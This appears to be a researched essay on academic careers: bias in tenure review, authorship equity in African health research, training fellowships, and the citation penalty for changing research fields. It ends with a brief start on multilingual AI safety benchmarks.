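For *Epistemic Exclusion in Promotion and Tenure Processes*, Edema-Sillo, Torres and colleagues collected 1,453 letters from outside experts about 293 candidates at one university. They planned to use software to look for language that belittled candidates' scholarship, and predicted more of it in letters about women, minorities and people whose main research concerned diversity or marginalised communities. Their conference abstract presents these predictions without results.

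A later paper by some of the same researchers, *External review letters in academic promotion and tenure decisions* (Madera, Spitzmueller and colleagues), compared 995 letters about 195 candidates with committees' votes. The researchers concluded that the letters reflect characteristics of the reviewers who write them. This is a reason to doubt how much any letter reveals about a candidate, but it doesn't settle whether experts write less favourably about diversity research.

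The best evidence on topics and long-term careers is still Heiberger and colleagues' study of sociology dissertations, in which graduates who had written about race were more likely to become advisers to doctoral students. Sociologists may value research on race more than economists or biologists do, so the same topic could help a scholar's career in one field and hurt it in another.

An experiment could separate the penalties more clearly. Researchers could give experienced committee members the same record of publications and grants, varying only the candidate's name and whether the papers concern race. The experiment with the fictional graduate student Daniel used a similar design. But some members might guess the purpose and behave more carefully than they would in a secret vote.

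### When a funder rejects the topic itself

In early 2025 the NIH began cancelling grants that no longer matched the Trump administration's priorities, including grants for research connected with diversity and gender identity. This was a clear topic penalty, because scientists lost money for work that reviewers had already approved.

A federal judge in Boston, William Young, ruled in June 2025 that the NIH grant cancellations before him were illegal. In August, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let the NIH withhold the money while the case continued. The majority thought that claims over cancelled grants probably belonged in the court that handles contract disputes with the government. A different 5–4 majority left in place Young's ruling against the internal guidance behind the cancellations, so scientists could have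 a good argument that the policy was unlawful and still go without their grants.

A funding cut that ignores race can still affect racial groups unequally. If the NIH had refused to fund anything on the 15 topics that Lauer and colleagues identified, it would have ruled out 50% of Black scientists' applications and 25% of everyone else's. But Black scientists submitted only 2% of all applications, so about 97% of the affected applications would have come from other scientists. These 15 topics are not the same as those the NIH targeted in 2025.

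## Do careers in region-based global health research lead to wider roles?

The NIH funds research on minority health in the United States less readily than work on many other subjects, but it is also one of the biggest funders of medical research in Africa. African scientists usually get that money through a partner at an American university, and careers in region-based global health research often begin in these partnerships. The tasks local scientists are given there affect which jobs they can do later.

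### Who does which part of the work

In a common arrangement, the partner in a rich country raises the money, chooses the question and writes the study protocol, while the local partner recruits patients and collects blood and data. *Patterns of biomedical science production in a sub-Saharan research center*, about a unit in Lambaréné, Gabon, compares local scientists in international studies to "field workers". Their Western partners designed the studies, managed the money and monitored quality. Someone who spends ten years in the local role becomes very good at running a trial but gets little practice in designing one or managing its budget. The arrangement isn't universal, since the Gabonese unit also ran studies started by its own scientists.

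*Global surgery research* notes that statistical analysis also tends to happen abroad, in universities or companies' research departments. It describes this as mostly reasonable, but recommends that funders insist on training for researchers in poorer countries.

Blood samples may also leave the country. For *In/dependent Collaborations*, Okwaro and Geissler (2015) interviewed African scientists about working with foreign partners. One said, "they give me the money and I get them the samples." Another said that no researcher would pay for a study and leave without the samples. A laboratory director said that when partners flew in, took samples and left, the collaboration soon ended.

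The division of labour affects who gets credit. In medical journals, the first author has usually done most of the daily work, and the last author is usually the senior scientist who led the study. People in the middle of a long list get much less credit, even if the study couldn't have happened without them.

### How often local scientists lead the papers

Of 7,100 papers published between 2014 and 2016 that each covered health in one sub-Saharan African country, 52.9% had a first author who worked in that country. Among the papers with more than one author, 45.8% had a last author who worked there.

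Those averages include about 2,250 papers with no authors from North America, Europe or other African countries, and nearly all of these had local first authors. Local scientists were first authors on only about a third of the other 4,846 papers. Their share was lowest, at 23.0%, when the outside partners all came from leading US universities, and highest, at 65.0%, when they all came from other African countries. However, about 23% of the papers with only African partners had no local author, compared with 17% of those with partners from leading US universities.

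These figures count scientists with posts in both Rwanda and the United States as American, but the pattern is similar if we count them as Rwandan. The figures don't prove that American partners push local scientists down the list. Studies that need an American partner may be larger and more expensive, and the partner may have done more of the work.

A local scientist may also gain from being a middle author. Local scientists working without outside partners wrote 60.6% of the papers in journals with no impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, but only 4.8% of those in journals with an impact factor above 10. A young Malawian scientist may therefore have to choose between leading a paper that few people read and being a middle author of a well-known one.

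*Who is telling the story?* (Mbaye, Gebeyehu and colleagues, 2019) covers 1,182 clinical trials and epidemiological studies on six infectious diseases, all conducted in Africa and reporting at least one laboratory test. Of the 1,109 papers with an author at an African institution, 49.8% had an African first author and 41.3% an African last author. Those are about 47% and 39% of all 1,182 papers. The paper counts anyone with an African affiliation as African, even if the person also had a post in London.

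| Disease | Papers | African first author | African last author | Laboratory tests in Africa | Acknowledged funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 386 | 51% | 36% | 74% | 80% |
| Malaria | 325 | 55% | 37% | 79% | 88% |
| Tuberculosis | 230 | 37% | 53% | 90% | 71% |
| Salmonellosis | 134 | 71% | 64% | 68% | 48% |
| Ebola | 77 | 29% | 23% | 78% | 64% |
| Buruli ulcer | 30 | 33% | 17% | 83% | 87% |

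For every disease, studies tested samples in African laboratories more often than they had an African scientist as last author. A shortage of laboratories therefore can't fully explain why scientists from outside Africa led so much of the research, although some studies may have done only the simplest tests locally.

Funding is a more likely explanation. African scientists led most often on salmonellosis, the disease whose papers were least likely to report funding. They were also last authors on 46.1% of epidemiological studies but only 30.2% of clinical trials, which generally cost more. Less than a tenth of the funding that papers acknowledged came from African sources. The comparison between diseases is rough because the salmonellosis papers go back to 1980 and the HIV papers only to 2014.

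### Is the gap closing?

Marwah, Pearl and colleagues, in *Representation of Authors From Low- and Middle-Income Countries (LMICs) in Trials*, examined trials from four leading medical journals in 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2023. Of 865 trials, 302 recruited participants in poorer countries. For each of these, Marwah and colleagues calculated:

representation index = share of authors from poorer countries ÷ share of recruiting countries that are poorer

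If a trial recruits in four countries, two of them poorer, and 5 of its 20 authors work in the poorer two, its index is 0.25 (the share of authors) divided by 0.5 (the share of countries), or 0.5. An index of 1 means the two shares match. The average rose only from 0.49 in 2008 to 0.53 in 2023.

Over the same period, the average share of authors from poorer countries fell from 0.34 to 0.23. Poorer countries also made up a smaller share of the places where each trial recruited, down from 0.62 to 0.41, so the fall in authorship may be a less serious setback than it looks. The index can't show whether authorship was fair, because it counts countries and not patients. A trial with 900 patients in Uganda and 100 in Britain would score the same as one with the numbers reversed.

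*Power, Place, and Publication* (2026) randomly sampled 150 articles that a leading tropical medicine journal published between January 2020 and July 2025. Only 36.7% had a first author from a poorer country, with no clear change over time, though the sample is too small to detect a modest improvement. *Global surgery research* cites a review of 786,779 global health publications that found modest yearly increases in first and last authors from poorer countries.

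As in economics, affiliations don't show where a scientist comes from. *Authorship trends in infectious diseases society of America affiliated journal articles* covers 1,308 papers on research in the poorest countries. About half of the first and last authors with an affiliation in one of those countries also had an affiliation elsewhere. Such an author could be a Ugandan with a second post in Baltimore or an American with an honorary title in Kampala.

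### What African HIV researchers said they gained

Okwaro spent five months at an HIV laboratory in an East African state university, which Okwaro and Geissler call UHL. They drew on 29 in-depth interviews, 20 with UHL staff and nine with researchers at other institutions.

Above all, the scientists gained the chance to do research. Their government usually provided only basic facilities and basic salaries for key staff. Without foreign money, one said, he would come to the laboratory, "read the newspapers and go back home in the evening". UHL began in the early 2000s with a doctor, a technician and a secretary, and later employed more than 56 people. Its director had been a postdoctoral researcher at the foreign university that developed a promising HIV vaccine. When the university needed somewhere to test the vaccine, he asked to be trained.

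Few of them had secure jobs. Foreign partners paid all the salaries on their projects, and only the director and his deputy held permanent university posts. Everyone else had short contracts, which paid comparatively well but came without a pension. One leading scientist had worked on one-year contracts for more than 11 years. Another complained that partners demanded international standards for the science but local standards for pay.

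Partners also kept control of important decisions. UHL had recruited volunteers at high risk of HIV, as the protocol required. When too few became infected within six months, the partners concluded that UHL had recruited the wrong people and ended the study. A former UHL scientist recalled partners saying during disagreements that they had "only hired us". Some African scientists held the title of principal investigator, the person formally in charge of a study, on projects that foreign partners had designed alone.

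Senior managers described the partnerships more favourably than junior staff did. The managers were better paid, spoke at conferences and co-authored papers, so their relationships with partners may have been more equal. They also had to keep partners happy, which gave them a reason to play down conflict. Okwaro had studied at the same university, which helped him win people's trust, but some junior staff still referred sensitive questions to management.

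UHL moved beyond its original specialism. As money from its first partner declined, it took on other infectious diseases, then heart disease, cancer and diabetes. The director compared it to a restaurant that had started with chicken and chips and now served hamburgers and sausages. The skills and equipment needed to run an HIV trial were evidently useful for other trials. But the laboratory followed the available grants, sometimes into subjects its scientists knew little about, so the change broadened the institution's work more than it gave researchers freedom to choose their own.

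Scientists had more say when they chose a foreign partner themselves and applied to a funder together, because the proposal set out each side's rights. They saw the greatest risk of exploitation when a foreign scientist sought an African partner to satisfy a funder's rules. New equipment did not guarantee independence, because a large foreign partner that paid for the best laboratory in the area could end up deciding who else worked there.

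Researchers in other fields reported similar benefits. Munung, Mayosi and de Vries (2017), in *Equity in international health research collaborations in Africa*, interviewed 17 genomics researchers in Africa. All said foreign-funded projects had been critical in building research capacity and had helped African scientists meet collaborators. Researchers who never joined such a project might have been less positive.

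### What happened to trainees

Training programmes offer a better way to follow individual careers. The NIH's Fogarty International Center runs one that gives young researchers a year of supervised work in a poorer country. In *Two Decades of Fogarty Training*, Wolfman, Hayes and colleagues (2026) surveyed the programme's 1,477 alumni about their later careers and received 690 responses. They analysed the current jobs of 427 people who had finished at least five years earlier. Of these, 62% worked in academia. Across all 427, 59% mainly did research and 24% mainly worked with patients.

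Most of the 427 respondents (71%) still worked on the topic they had trained in, perhaps by choice. The figures combine Americans and trainees from poorer countries, with about half of the respondents in each group. An American who leaves malaria research in Kenya for a job in Boston has had a very different career from a Kenyan who does the same.

A fellowship from TDR, a tropical disease programme at the World Health Organization (WHO), is more informative because it takes researchers from poorer countries. Fellows spend about a year at a drug company or research organisation, learning to manage clinical trials and meet regulators' requirements. *From fellows to leaders* (Vahedi, Assefa and colleagues, 2026) reports survey responses from 88 of the 126 living fellows who trained between 1999 and 2021. Of those 88, 43.2% were principal investigators or lead researchers when surveyed, and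 55.7% had won at least one competitive grant since the fellowship. Even if none of the fellows who didn't respond led research, the share for all 126 would be 30%.

Some fellows had moved into broader work. One was in charge of safety for a global vaccine programme, another was an executive director for drug safety at a pharmaceutical company, and a third worked in a unit on leadership and scientific ethics. The fellowship may have helped because every new drug needs trials and safety checks, whatever disease it treats. Skills in running trials and checking safety therefore transfer more easily than knowledge of how malaria spreads in one district.

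Most fellows (70.5%) lived in their country of citizenship, while 21.6% lived in rich countries, mainly for doctorates or research fellowships. The survey was meant for people who had gone back to institutions in poorer countries after training, so it leaves out anyone who emigrated immediately. The most common problem after returning home was a lack of research funding, which 39.8% reported.

Other programmes have published less about where their trainees end up. DELTAS Africa supported 11 research groups in its first phase, from 2015 to 2021, with $100 million from British funders, according to *Eliciting initial programme theories for a health research capacity strengthening initiative*. That paper examines how such programmes strengthen universities but doesn't follow the trainees. *African-led health research and capacity building* observes that leaders of newer African programmes are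 often former trainees of older ones, including Fogarty's. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many trainees reached such posts, because it looks only at people who succeeded.

CARTA, a group of African universities and research institutes, had supported 245 doctoral fellows by 2020. Of these, 97 had graduated, and graduates had taken up 72 postdoctoral opportunities, according to *Resilience of research capacity strengthening initiatives in Africa during crises*. *Transformed through the CARTA experience* puts the number of graduates at 145 by July 2023. These totals don't show how many went on to lead grants or change topics. CARTA's partner universities enrol their own junior lecturers, according to *Gender responsive multidisciplinary doctoral training program*, so a large share of fellows would probably have stayed in academia without CARTA.

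Researchers can publish many more papers without leading many more. *Impact of the Fogarty Training Program on Trainee and Institutional Research Capacity* followed 21 staff at an Indian government medical college. They contributed to 18 papers in the five years before the programme and 49 in a later five-year period, but the number they wrote as first authors rose only from 8 to 11. They were probably joining more of other people's projects, though 13 of the 21 had also started studies of their own. Seventeen still worked at the college.

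Trainees in the same programme can also have unequal careers afterwards. *Training Global Leaders in Perioperative Equity* compares 24 alumni from poorer countries with 20 from rich ones, all from a fellowship on fair access to surgical care. Those from rich countries had published an average of 11.7 papers each and were first author on 32.9% of them, while those from poorer countries had published 5.4 and were first author on 21.5%. But alumni from poorer countries were more often the senior author (on 10.0% of papers, compared with 4.7%), perhaps because they were older or had fewer senior colleagues.

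### How selection inflates the success rates

Fellowships go to people who already look likely to succeed. *It takes more than a fellowship program*, a paper about a fellowship for African doctoral students, states that competitive selection "guarantees that it attracts the best and most promising students". If that is true, many of them would have done well without the fellowship. When they started, the TDR fellows had a median age of 36, and 30.7% already had a doctorate.

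Neither the Fogarty nor the TDR survey had a comparison group, and both carry the caveat that their results don't show what the training caused. Funders could estimate the effect by comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, since they know whom they rejected. If 43% of a programme's fellows lead research ten years later, and 35% (an invented figure) of those applicants do too, the fellowship probably raised the chance by about 8 percentage points. This comparison wouldn't show whether the same people would have done as well in general medicine or statistics.

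### Who leads global health?

Even successful local researchers may find that the top jobs are far away. Bizcommunity cites a survey of 198 global health organisations, nearly 90% of which had their headquarters in North America or Western Europe. People from poorer countries could move to lead these organisations, but few seem to do so. Global Health 50/50, a group that monitors the organisations, reported in 2020 that roughly four in five of their leaders were citizens of rich countries. The figure doesn't show how many people from poorer countries applied, or whether employers had typecast them as experts on a single country.

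Jean-Jacques Muyembe, a Congolese microbiologist, became an international leader through local expertise. After a doctorate in Belgium, he investigated an unknown disease in the village of Yambuku in 1976. He took a sick nun to Kinshasa, and doctors there sent her blood to Belgium, where scientists found what turned out to be the Ebola virus. Muyembe got little credit for decades, which Bizcommunity calls a striking but perhaps extreme example of how foreign researchers can overshadow local ones.

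Muyembe kept working on Ebola, and during an outbreak in 1995 he gave eight patients blood from survivors. Seven of the patients lived. American government scientists later developed an antibody treatment from a survivor's blood, and Muyembe helped lead the Congolese trial that showed the treatment reduced deaths. By then he had run Congo's national biomedical research institute for two decades. The NIH co-sponsored the trial, and Japan paid for new laboratories at the institute.

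Quarraisha Abdool Karim, a South African epidemiologist, studied at Columbia University and then worked on HIV in KwaZulu-Natal, her home province. Her early surveys there showed that young women were much more likely than young men to be infected. In 2002 she helped found CAPRISA, a research centre in Durban, with NIH funding. With money from the US aid agency USAID and the South African government, CAPRISA ran a trial of a vaginal gel containing an HIV drug. The gel cut infections by 39%, although a larger trial later failed to confirm the benefit. In 2023 Abdool Karim became president of the World Academy of Sciences, which covers all the sciences.

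Both studied abroad but built their careers around institutions at home, where they could hire people and bring in partners. Neither had to give up a regional specialism to gain a wider role. But they are exceptional, and both worked on diseases that rich countries also feared.

### What happened when American money stopped

In January 2025 the US government froze most foreign aid, and in July it closed USAID as a separate agency. The freeze halted BRILLIANT, an HIV vaccine project, shortly before its first trial was due to start. African scientists had designed and led the project, but they depended on funding from USAID, which had committed more than $45 million.

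The NIH also changed its rules, announcing on 1 May 2025 that it would stop issuing grants that included foreign subawards until it had a new system for tracking the money. American universities usually pay African laboratories through subawards, which are parts of a grant that the main recipient passes to partners. Under the new system, the foreign partner would receive a separate award linked to the main grant.

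A funding pause of even a few months can end a job on a one-year contract. At a laboratory that employed people as UHL did, the director and deputy would keep their university salaries, while nurses, technicians and most scientists could lose their pay. CARTA's fellows are less at risk because their universities employ them as lecturers, although they could still lose research money.

Separate awards might eventually give African institutions more control, because an American university would no longer pass on their share. But the institutions would also have to manage more of the paperwork. Half of the TDR fellows said inadequate support from their institutions made it harder to win grants. UHL's deputy director said that hiring a nurse or buying a car could take more than six months because of university rules.

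## How hard is it to move out of a niche, and what has helped?

As funding for HIV research declined, UHL, the East African laboratory, moved into heart disease, cancer and diabetes. A laboratory can do this by hiring new staff. Individual scientists who change subject have to compete with people who have worked on the new subject for years, and their papers tend to have less impact the further they move, a pattern called the pivot penalty. The largest studies of this pattern cover scientists in general, so their results may not hold for scholars leaving origin-based niches.

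### Measuring the distance

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in *Nature*, measure how far a scientist has moved by comparing reference lists. They count how often a new paper cites each journal, then do the same for everything its author published in the previous three years. An earlier draft, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), sets out the formula. In words, it is:

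pivot size = 1 − (new count × old count, added up over all journals) ÷ (length of new list × length of old list)

The "length" of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. Dividing by it keeps a reference list from looking different just because it is long. The result is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if it cites none of them.

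Suppose a Kenyan scientist's recent papers cite a malaria journal 30 times and a medical statistics journal 40 times. Her new paper, on diabetes, cites the statistics journal 3 times and a diabetes journal 4 times. Only the statistics journal appears in both lists, so the top of the fraction is 40 × 3 = 120. The old list has a length of 50 (the square root of 900 + 1,600) and the new one a length of 5:

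pivot size = 1 − 120 ÷ (50 × 5) = 0.52

These numbers are invented, but a pivot of 0.52 is ordinary. The median pivot was 0.60 among 2020 papers on subjects other than Covid-19.

Three scientists who began writing about Covid-19 that year show the range of scores. One had worked on coronaviruses in camels and viruses in bats, and scored 0.18. Another had studied immune responses to HIV and influenza, and scored 0.51. The third had modelled urban crime, and scored 0.95.

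The measure is based on which literature a scientist cites, not which country the research is about. A labour economist who switches from studying wages in Nairobi to wages in Chicago may keep citing the same labour journals, and the measure would then show almost no pivot. If she had mainly cited African studies journals before, the same switch would count as a large pivot. Leaving an origin-based niche could therefore be a small pivot or a very large one, depending on what the scholar has been citing.

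### The size of the penalty

Hill and colleagues applied the measure to about 26 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. They called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The pattern held in 93% of the 154 fields they examined.

Most scientists never write a highly cited paper, so the effect on ordinary papers may matter more for careers. Papers with the smallest pivots averaged the 58th percentile for citations in their field and year, while those with the largest averaged the 36th. Papers with large pivots were also harder to publish. Virtually all preprints with the smallest pivots were published as articles within five years, but only two thirds of those with the largest were.

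The penalty grew over the five decades, overall and in 88% of fields. Hill and colleagues think this fits a long-term narrowing of expertise, since the more knowledge a subject accumulates, the more a newcomer has to learn before contributing. If they are right, leaving a niche is harder for a scholar today than it was in the 1970s.

The penalty for patents was smaller but still clear. About 8.0% of patents with the smallest pivots were among the most cited in their class, compared with 3.8% of those with the largest.

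### Is it the move, or the people who move?

Scientists who change subject may have been less successful to begin with. Hill and colleagues checked for this by comparing papers by the same person. The papers closest to a scientist's earlier work were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than that scientist's other papers, and the most distant were 1.8 points less likely. This gap of 3.9 points is smaller than the 5.2 points found when comparing different people, so selection seems to explain about a quarter of the larger gap. In a smaller sample of papers from 2005 to 2010, it explained nearly half.

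Comparing scientists with themselves doesn't remove every difference. A scientist might change subject because a grant ran out or a project failed, and then write a weaker paper for lack of money. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at retractions, which can push people out of a line of research at a time they did not choose. For 13,455 retracted papers, they followed scientists who had cited one of the papers at least twice before the retraction but had not written it. They compared these scientists with similar ones who had cited other papers from the same journal and year.

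After the retraction, the affected scientists' average pivot grew by 0.037 more than the comparison group's, and their chance of a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points more. Dividing one by the other gives the implied effect of a full pivot, from 0 to 1:

0.7 ÷ 0.037 ≈ 19 percentage points

This natural experiment is the best evidence that moving itself lowers impact. The 19-point figure is hard to believe, though, since only 5% of papers are hits. The division assumes that a retraction harms these scientists only by making them move. It could also make other researchers less willing to cite anything on the subject, including papers by people who stayed.

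### How much of the penalty is typecasting?

Readers may ignore a newcomer's paper because they know the author for something else, or because the paper is weaker. To separate the two explanations, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person in the same journal, where the readers should be much the same. The penalty was 26% smaller than when they compared the same person's papers across different journals. Reputation therefore seems to explain some of the penalty, but most of it remained even with a familiar audience.

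Influential papers usually combine sources that others in the field already cite together, and add a few unusual combinations. The papers that moved far from their authors' earlier work had plenty of unusual combinations but few familiar ones, as one might expect from authors who knew their old subject better than the new one.

Zuckerman and colleagues' theory of typecasting predicts that veterans find it harder than novices to move into other work. The evidence is mixed. When Hill and colleagues compared different people, the penalty for pivoting increased slightly with each year of a career. When they compared papers by the same person, a full pivot cut the chance of a hit by 5.0 percentage points in the first three years, 3.7 points in years four to nine, and 3.1 points after that. These estimates are too imprecise to establish that newcomers face a larger penalty, but they don't support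 the idea that newcomers can move without one. They also come only from people who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years, which few novices have done.

### The Covid-19 test

In 2020 scientists from almost every field began studying Covid-19. The median pivot for Covid-19 papers was 0.82, compared with 0.60 for other papers that year. Because citations take time to accumulate, Hill and colleagues judged the 2020 papers by how often their journals had published hit papers in the past.

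Covid-19 papers had more impact than average, but their impact was lower the further their authors had moved from their earlier work, according to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?*. Larger pivots went with lower impact in only 59.5% of fields for Covid-19 papers, compared with 89.5% for other papers published in 2020. Some of those fields had few Covid-19 papers, which makes their results erratic. Sudden demand for a subject may also make readers less particular about who writes on it.

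### Objections to the measure

The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, commissioned one for the 2024 draft. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) lists the evaluator's concerns: the draft said little about the benefits of pivoting, the rewards might arrive late, journals' preferences might have changed, and fields might be a better unit of analysis than journals.

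Hill and colleagues partly address the objection to journals in the published version. When they replaced some 40,000 journals with 154 fields, pivots looked smaller but the penalty remained. Journals work badly in a few areas, such as computer science, where publication databases treat each year's proceedings of a conference as a new journal, so a researcher can appear to move without changing subject. Three small branches of computing were among the ten fields with no penalty, although the larger branches showed the usual penalty.

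Later benefits of moving to a new subject are harder to rule out. Hill and colleagues found a similar penalty whether they counted citations over two, five or ten years, so the papers don't seem to catch up. But writing a poorly cited first paper in the new subject may teach a researcher enough to write a good third one. By then the researcher's own record includes the new subject's journals, so the third paper counts as a small pivot, and its success would count as evidence for staying in the same subject.

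Selection also affects who appears in the data, though the evaluator does not list it. Hill and colleagues included only people with at least five papers or patents, so anyone who tried to move early and then gave up research is missing. They also measured a paper's impact, not whether its author got a job. A scientist who moves to a subject with many vacancies could end up with fewer citations but a better career.

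### Careers that improved after a change

In *Become a better you*, Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021) found a more encouraging result in the records of more than 14,000 physicists. The more physicists changed direction, the more likely they were to produce work with greater impact than their earlier papers. Those who changed direction more also published about as fast as those who kept to familiar topics.

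This is hard to reconcile with the pivot penalty, but the two studies may cover different stages of a move. Yu and colleagues followed the direction of whole careers and describe people who managed to "establish themselves in a new field". Hill and colleagues compared each paper with the author's recent work, so they captured the difficult period just after a move. Physicists whose move failed may also have published too little afterwards to be counted.

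Changing direction once is different from changing often. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) links frequent switching in the first 12 years of a career to fewer papers and fewer citations per paper. After that, frequent switchers published more than others, but their papers still averaged fewer citations. Scientists in secure positions are freer to switch often, so neither pattern shows the effect of switching itself. Still, together with Yu and colleagues' result, these patterns are a reason to prefer one well-prepared move to several speculative ones.

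### Moving before a career begins

A scholar might avoid the penalty by changing subject before building a reputation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the programme.

These applicants had slightly lower grades on average. After adjusting for grades, test scores, demographics and programme, Xiang and colleagues found that an average-sized change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points. The university accepted 15% of applications, so that is roughly 142 offers per 1,000 instead of 150. Having an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale was about the same disadvantage.

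After admission, students who had made an average-sized change of subject were 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given point than comparable students who hadn't. They published about as much and were cited about as often, with no sign of the occasional exceptional success that might justify the risk. The true disadvantage could be larger, because the students who enrolled were only those whom admissions committees had found most convincing. It is also possible that people less attached to any one discipline both change subject and drop out more often.

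The admissions penalty is small enough that it shouldn't deter a scholar who wants to leave an origin-based subject from applying. But the evidence covers only changes of discipline, so an economics graduate who had written about Ghana and applied to study economics wouldn't count as having moved.

### The price of changing a scientist's mind

Money might help researchers move. Myers, an economist at Harvard, studied how scientists responded when the NIH invited applications on particular topics. A 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

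The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), gives no dollar figure in its abstract but still concludes that switching costs are large. The $1 million figure is better read as a sign of scientists' reluctance to switch than as the price of persuading a particular scientist, because it comes from a statistical model of who applied for which funding, not from funders raising an offer until someone agreed to switch.

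Scientists were much more likely to apply for a grant when its topic closely resembled their past work. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the advertised topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. ACSH, an American group that comments on science, reports in its account of Myers's work that many scientists who did change topics returned to their main interests when the grant ended.

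If established scientists barely respond to money, funders probably channel scholars mostly early in their careers, before they have past work for a new topic to resemble. Kalinga was still a doctoral student when a grant for work on Malawi changed her thesis. The same offer might have failed ten years later, and so might an offer to return to American fiction after ten years of work on Malawi.

Myers found that more productive scientists apply for targeted research, which may more than offset its extra cost.

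### Specialists in fast and slow fields

Whether breadth helps also depends on how quickly a field is changing. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) uses the collapse of the Soviet Union as a natural experiment. Soviet mathematicians had been ahead in some areas of theoretical mathematics, but much of their work was little known in the West. When it became accessible, those areas suddenly began to advance faster for mathematicians elsewhere, while other areas continued at their earlier pace.

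Generalists, who worked across several areas, did better where change was slow, while specialists did better where it was fast because they knew enough to use the new results. Other mathematicians were also more likely to choose specialists as collaborators in the fast areas and generalists in the slow ones.

This is stronger causal evidence than a simple comparison of broad and narrow careers, because mathematicians had no control over when the Soviet Union collapsed. It suggests that specialists do well while their niche is developing quickly, and that outsiders will struggle to enter a fast-moving field without a specialist to work with. When the niche slows down, the same specialists may wish they had a wider range. However, the study is about creative output in mathematics, where theorists need neither fieldwork nor local languages.

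### Country names in titles

Some research on a scholar's home region reaches readers who have no interest in that region, but titles may make this harder. *North and South* (Castro Torres and Alburez-Gutierrez, 2022) examined more than half a million social science articles and found that those about richer countries named the country in the title less often than those about poorer ones. A study of wages in Ghana can therefore appear to be about Ghana, even when a similar study in Ohio would appear to be about wages in general.

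That evidence is correlational, and a count of titles can't show whether the country's name puts readers off. *Mentioning the Sample's Country in the Article's Title Leads to Bias in Research Evaluation* (Kahalon et al., 2022) concludes that, in psychology, naming the country does affect how people judge the work. Testing this requires an experiment in which readers judge the same study with and without the country in its title.

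Leaving the country out of a title would be easy. Scott's *Weapons of the Weak* grew out of research in a Malaysian village and Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* out of observations of the Nigerian railways, and neither title mentions the place. But these are two famous successes, and no one knows how many books with equally general titles went unnoticed. Omitting the country also withholds information that readers need to decide whether a result applies elsewhere. It might be fairer for papers about Ohio to name Ohio in their titles as well. A more general title also won't help much with an employer who reads the whole CV.

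### Training in a discipline as well as a region

American area specialists who also belonged to a discipline still had somewhere to work when regional funding fell, despite the quarrels between area studies and the disciplines. The evidence is historical and has no comparison group. Specialists who trained only in a region may have differed in other ways from those who also trained in a discipline.

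Xiang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since applicants without a degree in the subject were less likely to get in and slower to finish. The evidence is correlational, but it covers a whole university over ten years. For someone in an origin-based niche, the practical choice is often which department to write the thesis in. Someone who researches Ghanaian schools for a doctorate in economics can later apply to study schools anywhere as an economist, whereas with a doctorate in African studies they would be changing discipline.

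Combining the two need not confuse employers, at least in sociology, where dissertations with novel combinations of topics went with greater success.

### Methods that work elsewhere

In the malaria example, the scientist's pivot was 0.52 rather than 1 because she kept using the same statistics, and the statistics journal was the only one that appeared in both of her reference lists. A method used in both subjects makes the pivot smaller and gives the newcomer something that people in the new field already understand.

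No experiment has tested whether portable skills help researchers leave a niche, and the evidence from careers is descriptive. The TDR fellows who moved into drug safety had learned such skills, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much the skills helped. Scientists also need the chance to learn them, which local partners who only recruit patients may not get.

Wang, who worked on the pivot study, told Physics World that scientists who move should base their new work on the conventions of either the old field or the new one. The advice fits the finding that papers far from a scientist's earlier work lack familiar combinations of sources, but no one in the study was assigned to follow it.

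### Co-authors and referees outside the niche

Someone established in the new field can supply knowledge the newcomer lacks and vouch for them. Xiang and colleagues found a hint of this in recommendation letters. An average-sized change of subject lowered the chance of admission by about 1.1 percentage points for applicants without a referee in the target field, compared with about 0.3 points for applicants who had one.

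The difference between the two is not statistically significant on the study's main measure of distance, but it is on both alternative measures. The difference is also only a correlation. A professor of economics who agrees to recommend a historian has probably seen that historian do good economics, so the letter may reflect ability as much as it helps. Even then, the letter would be useful to an applicant, because committees can't otherwise see that ability.

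Co-authors appear to help working scientists change topics, but they don't remove the penalty for moving. Covid-19 papers had on average 1.5 more authors than usual for their fields, and the scientists writing them worked with new co-authors unusually often. Hill and colleagues found that larger teams and teams with new co-authors had more impact, but within each kind of team, papers still did worse the further their authors had moved from their earlier work. Aigner and colleagues' estimate for economists in developing countries who write with American co-authors is more encouraging, but it concerns location more than topic.

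Wang suggests that institutions pair people who change fields with established scholars in the new field, and give them funding or protected time. Money alone may not be enough, because the penalty for changing fields appeared in papers with and without a grant. Papers with the largest pivots were the least likely to have a grant, as most grants fund work the applicant already has the record to carry out. A scholar leaving a niche may therefore have to do the first work in the new field unpaid, or in hours meant for the old one.

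## How closely does multilingual AI safety work resemble these niches?

Researchers who leave a niche have less to learn if the new field uses the same methods. Some tasks in multilingual AI safety depend on knowing a particular language, while others are the same as in English-language safety research. Some multilingual safety researchers could therefore find it much easier than others to change fields.

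Most of the work starts from the finding that AI models' safeguards are weaker in some languages than in English. Researchers measure the difference, try to reduce it, or study why it exists.

### Writing and translating test questions

Researchers usually test a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that lets them compare models. For a new language, they can translate English questions or ask speakers of the language to write their own. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them on safety. Native speakers produced all the material in eight benchmarks, while 25 combined native, translated or machine-generated material.

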